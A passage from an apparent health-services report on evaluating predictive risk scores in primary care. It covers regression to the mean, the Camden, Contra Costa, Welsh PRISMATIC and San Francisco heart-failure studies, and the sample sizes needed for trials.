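A clinic without an analyst can still do much of this checking. A quality manager can lead the design review with the 2022 checklist, because most of its questions depend more on knowing the patients than on knowing statistics. The same person can make a spreadsheet with one row per patient and columns for group, flag and hospital admission, then count rows to calculate sensitivity and positive predictive value for each group. Clinicians can read the charts of patients the score missed.

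Calibration tests, intervals and pooled analysis require statistical training. A health center controlled network, a group of clinics that shares technology and data staff, is the natural place to find someone with that training. One analyst there could test the same score for every member, using far more outcomes than any single clinic has. A shared record supplier such as OCHIN or a nearby university could also do this. The New York team's playbook could save the analyst some time.

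Government help is less certain. In June, Olsen (2026) reported in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the health sector had asked HHS for support in evaluating AI tools. If a clinic cannot find an analyst or a vendor willing to share results by patient group, it would do better to keep a simple list of patients with recent hospital stays or gaps in care, because its own staff can see the list's faults.

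## Whether using a score improves care

Even a score that passes every check improves care only if staff act on it and what they do works. Suppose the invented clinic's nurse calls the 50 patients with the highest scores, 15 of whom would otherwise be admitted to hospital. Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, cite an estimate that one in five emergency admissions is avoidable. On that estimate, even perfect help would prevent only three of the 15 admissions. If the nurse reaches a third of the patients on the list, about the share that the care management programme in Washington State contacted, the calls would prevent one of the clinic's 60 admissions.

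Whether a risk score improves care depends on the support that flagged patients receive. A phone call cannot house a homeless patient, and a care plan does little if the clinic has no community nurses to carry it out. The programme cannot help some flagged patients, either because their disease is too advanced or because specialists already do everything a care manager could suggest.

Staff may also respond to a high score by sending the patient to hospital. For example, a doctor who visits a patient because of his high score may find an untreated infection and rightly admit him. Using the score would then raise admissions while improving care, so researchers cannot tell from admissions alone whether a score does harm.

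### Regression to the mean

People chosen because a measurement was unusually high tend to have a lower one next time, even if nobody helps them. This effect, called regression to the mean, happens because an extreme result usually reflects some bad luck as well as lasting illness, and the bad luck seldom repeats.

Suppose a clinic has 100 patients who are chronically ill and 900 who are mostly healthy, and each patient's risk stays the same from year to year.

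| Patients | Chance of admission each year | Admitted in year 1 | Of those, admitted again in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steadily ill | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 900 mostly healthy | 5% | 45 | 2 |
| Total | | 95 | 27 |

If the clinic enrols all 95 patients in a programme that has no effect, about 70% fewer of them will be admitted to hospital the following year. Across the clinic, about 95 patients will still be admitted, because other patients will be admitted instead. A before-and-after study that follows only the enrolled patients would not count these others, so the programme would look like a great success.

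In the New York data, the share of patients with ten or more hospital or emergency days fell from 4.8% to 2.9% in a year. A programme that enrolled the whole group in January 2015 could therefore have claimed a 40% reduction without helping anyone, and it could have counted patients who died or moved away as successes.

Choosing patients by predicted risk instead of past admissions reduces the problem, but high scores also come largely from recent hospital use. An evaluator could compare flagged patients' outcomes with their predicted risk instead of their previous year's use. Predicted risk is a fairer baseline if the score is well calibrated, though predictions can go out of date, as the veterans' score did. The best protection is a comparison group chosen in the same way and at the same time.

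### The Camden trial and Medicaid outreach

The Camden Coalition, a non-profit in Camden, New Jersey, sent nurses, social workers and community health workers to help people who were repeatedly admitted to hospital. It chose them by their recent admissions and complex needs, not by a machine-learning score. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues published a randomised trial of the programme in 2020. All 800 patients joined while in hospital and had at least one other stay in the previous six months.

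Over the six months after discharge, 62.3% of patients in the programme and 61.7% of the control group went back into hospital. Without a control group, the programme would have appeared to cut the share of patients admitted by 38 percentage points, because all of its patients had been in hospital in the six months before they joined, but the control group's share fell just as much.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Its 95% confidence interval ran from about 6 points fewer readmissions to 7.6 points more.

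Two reanalyses examined why the programme had not reduced readmissions. In 2024, Finkelstein and colleagues linked 561 of the patients to Medicaid records and found that the programme had raised the share who saw an outpatient clinician within 14 days of discharge by 15 percentage points. Staff had therefore improved the coordination of care, but this was not enough to reduce readmissions. A 2023 reanalysis suggested that readmissions fell among patients who were likely to engage closely with the programme. This finding is worth following up, but it needs a new trial because it came from a search for subgroups after the main result was known.

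Some evidence from Medicaid is more encouraging. In a randomised study published in 2022, Contra Costa County, California, used predicted risk to select adults on Medicaid and offered some of them a year of help with social needs. Those offered help had fewer hospital admissions than the control group, but no clear reduction in emergency visits.

The 2026 study in Washington State reported much larger reductions, but clinics in both groups offered outreach, so the study cannot show how patients would have fared without it.

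### The Welsh trial

The Camden and Contra Costa trials tested the effect of the help patients received, not the effect of using a score, because the researchers chose patients for both groups in the same way. Most trials that involve a risk score do this. *Predictive risk stratification model* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reviews 11 earlier studies, none of which compared care with and without a score. It also reports PRISMATIC, a Welsh trial that made this comparison by giving general practices access to a score at different times.

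The score, PRISM, uses 37 variables to predict a patient's risk of an emergency admission in the next year. It divides each practice's patients into four groups, from the 80% at lowest risk to the 0.5% at highest risk. It ranked patients reasonably well, with a c-statistic of 0.749, but it underestimated the highest risks. Practices also got two hours of training, a handbook and support from two local GPs, and could decide how to use the score.

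PRISMATIC was a stepped-wedge trial. All 32 practices began without the score and received it in stages between 2013 and early 2014. The researchers grouped the practices into 11 clusters and randomized the order in which the clusters received the score. During the rollout, they could compare practices that had the score with those still waiting, which helps to separate the effect of the score from seasonal changes and long-term trends. They followed 230,099 patients through routine records until September 2014.

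The Welsh health service was also paying practices to identify and review high-risk patients. Practices in the trial did not have to do this until they had PRISM, so the trial measured the combined effect of the score and the payment.

Snooks and colleagues reported that use of almost every service rose. The table gives the rates and the adjusted differences between them, with the reported changes in the last column.

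| Per patient per year | Without PRISM | With PRISM | Adjusted difference | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admissions | 0.161 | 0.167 | +0.005 | +1% |
| Emergency department visits | 0.359 | 0.361 | +0.006 | +3% |
| Days in hospital | 0.79 | 0.73 | −0.010 | +3% |
| Outpatient visits | 1.70 | 1.72 | +0.035 | +5% |
| Total cost of care | £1,535 | £1,548 | +£76 | – |

A later paper by the same group gives the extra cost as £72. The score itself cost about 12 pence per patient per year. Death rates were similar, at 9.58 per 1,000 patients a year without PRISM and 9.25 with it. Patients were slightly less satisfied with their care when their practice had PRISM.

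Patients' physical health scores rose by about 1.5 points, which the researchers describe as an improvement. This is doubtful because higher scores on this questionnaire should mean better health, yet without PRISM the highest-risk group averaged 41.6 and the lowest-risk group only 36.8. If someone reversed the scale by mistake, the rise means that patients' physical health got worse.

### Why one trial gave rises of 1% and 3%

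Snooks and colleagues report a 1% rise in emergency admissions, but a summary from the NIHR, the British research funder that paid for the trial, gives about 3%. The two figures appear to come from different analyses.

The 3% matches the adjusted difference of 0.005 divided by 0.161, the rate without PRISM. This difference was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval ran from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 10%.

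The 1% comes from an analysis on a logarithmic scale. Most patients had no admissions and a few had many, so the researchers replaced each patient's yearly rate, y, with ln(1 + y) to keep those few from dominating the result. The average of ln(1 + y) was 0.011 higher with PRISM (interval 0.010 to 0.013). This means that 1 + y rose by about 1%, which is not the same as a 1% rise in admissions.

The logarithmic result also has a more serious weakness. Patients spent an average of 226 days in the trial without PRISM and 364 days with it, and this alone can produce a difference. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same true rate throughout, 100 admissions a year, and nobody goes in twice:

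| | 226 days | 364 days |
|---|---|---|
| Patients admitted | 62 | 100 |
| Yearly rate for each patient admitted | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Average yearly rate, all patients | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average of ln(1 + y), all patients | 0.060 | 0.069 |

The logarithmic average is higher in the longer period although nothing has changed. The gap is almost 0.010, close to the 0.011 the trial reported. The researchers' model also adjusted for season, trend and patients' characteristics, so this example does not prove that the rise was an artefact. But it does mean that the narrow interval is weak evidence that admissions rose. The same effect could explain why days in hospital fell in the plain averages but rose on the logarithmic scale.

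The NIHR summary also reports that 7.1% of patients had an emergency admission with PRISM and 4.7% without it. The period with PRISM was 61% longer, so more patients would have been admitted during it anyway. Snooks and colleagues adjusted for the number of days and still found 44% higher odds of an admission with PRISM, which is hard to reconcile with yearly rates of 0.161 and 0.167.

The cost result does not depend on the logarithmic scale, but it has other problems. The unadjusted difference was £13, so most of the £76 comes from the statistical adjustment. About 60% of the extra cost was for the 80% of patients at lowest risk, and staff using the score gave these patients little attention.

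PRISMATIC is therefore good evidence that giving this score to practices did not reduce emergency admissions by more than a few per cent, but much weaker evidence that the score increased them.

### What practice staff did with the score

Staff hardly used PRISM, logging in 260 times during the trial, or about eight times per practice. Evans, Dale and colleagues (2021), in *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice*, interviewed GPs and practice managers at 18 of the practices. Most said they had used the score mainly to earn the payment, for a few weeks and on fewer than 0.5% of their patients. By the end, only two practices were still using it.

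Typically, someone printed a list of the patients at highest risk and the doctors discussed it at a meeting. They already knew most of the names. Some practices then visited patients, changed their medicines or made up packs of emergency drugs for weekends. A few added an alert to the patient's record so that receptionists would offer an early appointment.

Staff had little else to offer because community health and social services were too stretched to take on more people. Several staff thought medium-risk patients would have benefited more, since those at the top of the list already had all the help available.

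One GP described how the reviews could raise admissions: "we ended up admitting them because we'd seen them and they looked unwell". Evans and colleagues suggest that the scores made doctors more cautious, or that the extra contact made patients more aware of their poor health and more willing to seek emergency care. Doctors may also have had less time for everyone else.

These explanations cannot account for much of an overall rise, though they are believable for individual patients. An adjusted increase of 0.005 admissions per patient is about 1,150 extra admissions a year across the trial. The highest-risk group contained only 1,129 people, so each would have needed roughly one more admission a year to account for the rise. Their average instead fell from 3.48 to 3.30. Regression to the mean probably explains part of that fall, since the researchers grouped patients by their scores at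 the start. Eight logins per practice are also unlikely to have taken much of the doctors' time away from other patients.

### The English follow-up

The Welsh government stopped its planned rollout of the software after the trial. Kingston, Snooks and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Emergency admission Predictive RIsk Stratification Models* that this saves £220 million a year. The saving works out at about £72 for each of Wales's roughly three million residents, so it is only as certain as the trial's cost result.

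More than 95% of practices in England had already joined a scheme to find and manage patients at high risk, which was funded with £480 million between 2014 and 2017. Most of these practices used a risk score. A planned national evaluation never happened.

PRISMATIC 2 aims to fill that gap. Its researchers planned to track monthly emergency admissions in about 205 areas of England from 2010 to 2021 and look for a change when each area approved a risk score. They also planned to compare patients' health at admission before and after approval, in about 30 areas that approved a score in mid-2014 and about 10 that approved one at least two years later or not at all. This comparison could show whether doctors had begun to admit people who were less ill. Interviews with about 48 staff and discussions with about 32 patients would cover how people react to the scores.

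The approval date does not reliably show when staff began using a score, or whether they ever did. If English practices used their scores as little as the Welsh ones did, the study might find no change in admissions even if using the scores more would help. PRIME Centre Wales' *Predictive RIsk Stratification Models* gives July 2025 as the project's end date, but in June 2026 it still listed the outputs as "to follow".

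Other studies have had mixed results. A review of 36 case management programmes found no overall reduction in hospital use, though the four that selected patients using a risk model based on routine data had favourable results. Kingston and colleagues also mention an American study in which admissions fell gradually after a score came into use. PRISMATIC followed patients for an average of one year with the score, so it could have missed a slow improvement.

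### The San Francisco programme

Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital achieved better results by starting from a specific problem. *Reducing Readmissions in the Safety Net Through AI and Automation* (2025) reports that heart failure accounted for more than 40% of the hospital's unplanned readmissions. Heart failure patients who used methamphetamine were at the highest risk. Treatment varied from doctor to doctor, and staff had no reliable way to identify the patients most likely to return.

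The programme had three main parts:

- A tool in the record system guided doctors through heart failure treatment and discharge, including a follow-up appointment within seven days.
- A commercial model from Epic predicted each patient's risk of an unplanned readmission.
- A team with experts in heart failure, addiction, palliative care and social medicine met every month to plan care for the patients at highest predicted risk.

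The share of heart failure patients readmitted within 30 days fell from 27.9% to 23.9%. The study used an interrupted time series, which tests whether a trend changes when a programme begins, on data from October 2015 to January 2023. It also compared the San Francisco hospital with five other safety-net hospitals in California. After the programme began, the odds of readmission fell about 9% a year faster in San Francisco than at the other hospitals.

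The racial gap in readmissions also closed. In 2018, Black patients with heart failure had 49% higher adjusted odds of readmission than other patients, but by 2022 there was no difference. Black patients' odds also fell faster than they did at the comparison hospitals, so a general improvement across California's safety net probably doesn't explain the whole change.

The risk of death also fell, to 18% below its level in the three years before the programme. This matters because a hospital can reduce readmissions by turning away people who need care, and some earlier programmes elsewhere coincided with higher mortality. But the researchers had death records only for San Francisco, so they could not check whether survival had improved as much at the other hospitals.

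The researchers could not tell how much of this was due to the model, because the hospital also made other changes. They think hospitals without predictive AI could still improve care with the treatment tool, and they recommend starting with such tools. The racial gap closed while the hospital was using a model that included no social information, which suggests that more consistent treatment and help with drug use mattered more than the details of the prediction.

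The published accuracy figures don't settle the question either. The model flagged 80% of the patients who later returned, and 21% of those it flagged returned. That 21% is lower than the readmission rate among all the heart failure patients, so it presumably comes from a wider group. It is therefore unclear how well the model ranked the heart failure patients.

The researchers acknowledge that regression to the mean could also have contributed, since the hospital began with the highest readmission rate in the comparison. It is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because the rate had been high for several years and was, if anything, rising.

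The hospital kept $7.2 million in performance payments over six years by meeting its readmission targets, while the treatment tool cost $1 million to develop. This comparison leaves out the cost of the specialist team. A community clinic would need to pay for similar staff and might not receive performance payments.

### What each kind of study can prove

| Design | Example | What it can show | Main weakness |
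|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after, no comparison group | The Camden programme's patients alone | That outcomes changed | Regression to the mean can produce the whole change |
| Interrupted time series with comparison hospitals | San Francisco | That a trend changed more than elsewhere | Other changes at the same hospital may be responsible |
| Clinics compared without randomisation | Washington State | That outcomes differed between two ways of ranking patients | The clinics may have differed in other ways |
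| Patients randomised after selection | Camden | Whether the support helps the people selected | Does not test the method of selection |
| Clinics randomised to get a score at different times | PRISMATIC | Whether supplying the score changes care | Results depend on how staff use it and on the adjustment for time |

To learn whether a score adds anything to a support programme, researchers would have to give every clinic the same support and randomise how the clinics choose patients for it. Half the clinics could use the score and half a simple rule, such as calling everyone with a recent hospital stay. None of the studies in the table did this.

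For underserved patients, a trial should count how many people in each group were flagged by the score, how many were reached by staff, how many accepted help and how many were later hospitalized. If uninsured patients do no better, these counts can show whether the score missed them, staff did not reach them by phone or the help did not work. The trial should also follow patients the score did not flag, because staff may have less time for them.

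Admissions and costs need careful interpretation, because good support can raise both among people who had gone without treatment. Measuring deaths, blood pressure or how well patients can manage daily life alongside admissions would help to separate useful extra care from waste. The trial should report each group's results as well as the gap between groups.

Differences between groups take many patients to detect. Suppose 30% of flagged patients would go into hospital and a programme might reduce that to 24%. For an 80% chance of detecting the reduction, a trial with individual randomisation needs roughly:

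2.8² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 0.06² ≈ 850 patients in each arm

If staff reach only a third of the patients and the rest get no benefit, the average reduction shrinks to 2 points, and the trial needs about 8,100 patients in each arm. Detecting a difference in benefit between two halves of the patients takes about four times as many, if that difference is as large as the average benefit. A trial that randomises whole clinics usually needs still more, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. A single clinic with 50 calls to make cannot run such a trial, but a network could if its members agreed to introduce the score in random order and record the same outcomes for the same groups.
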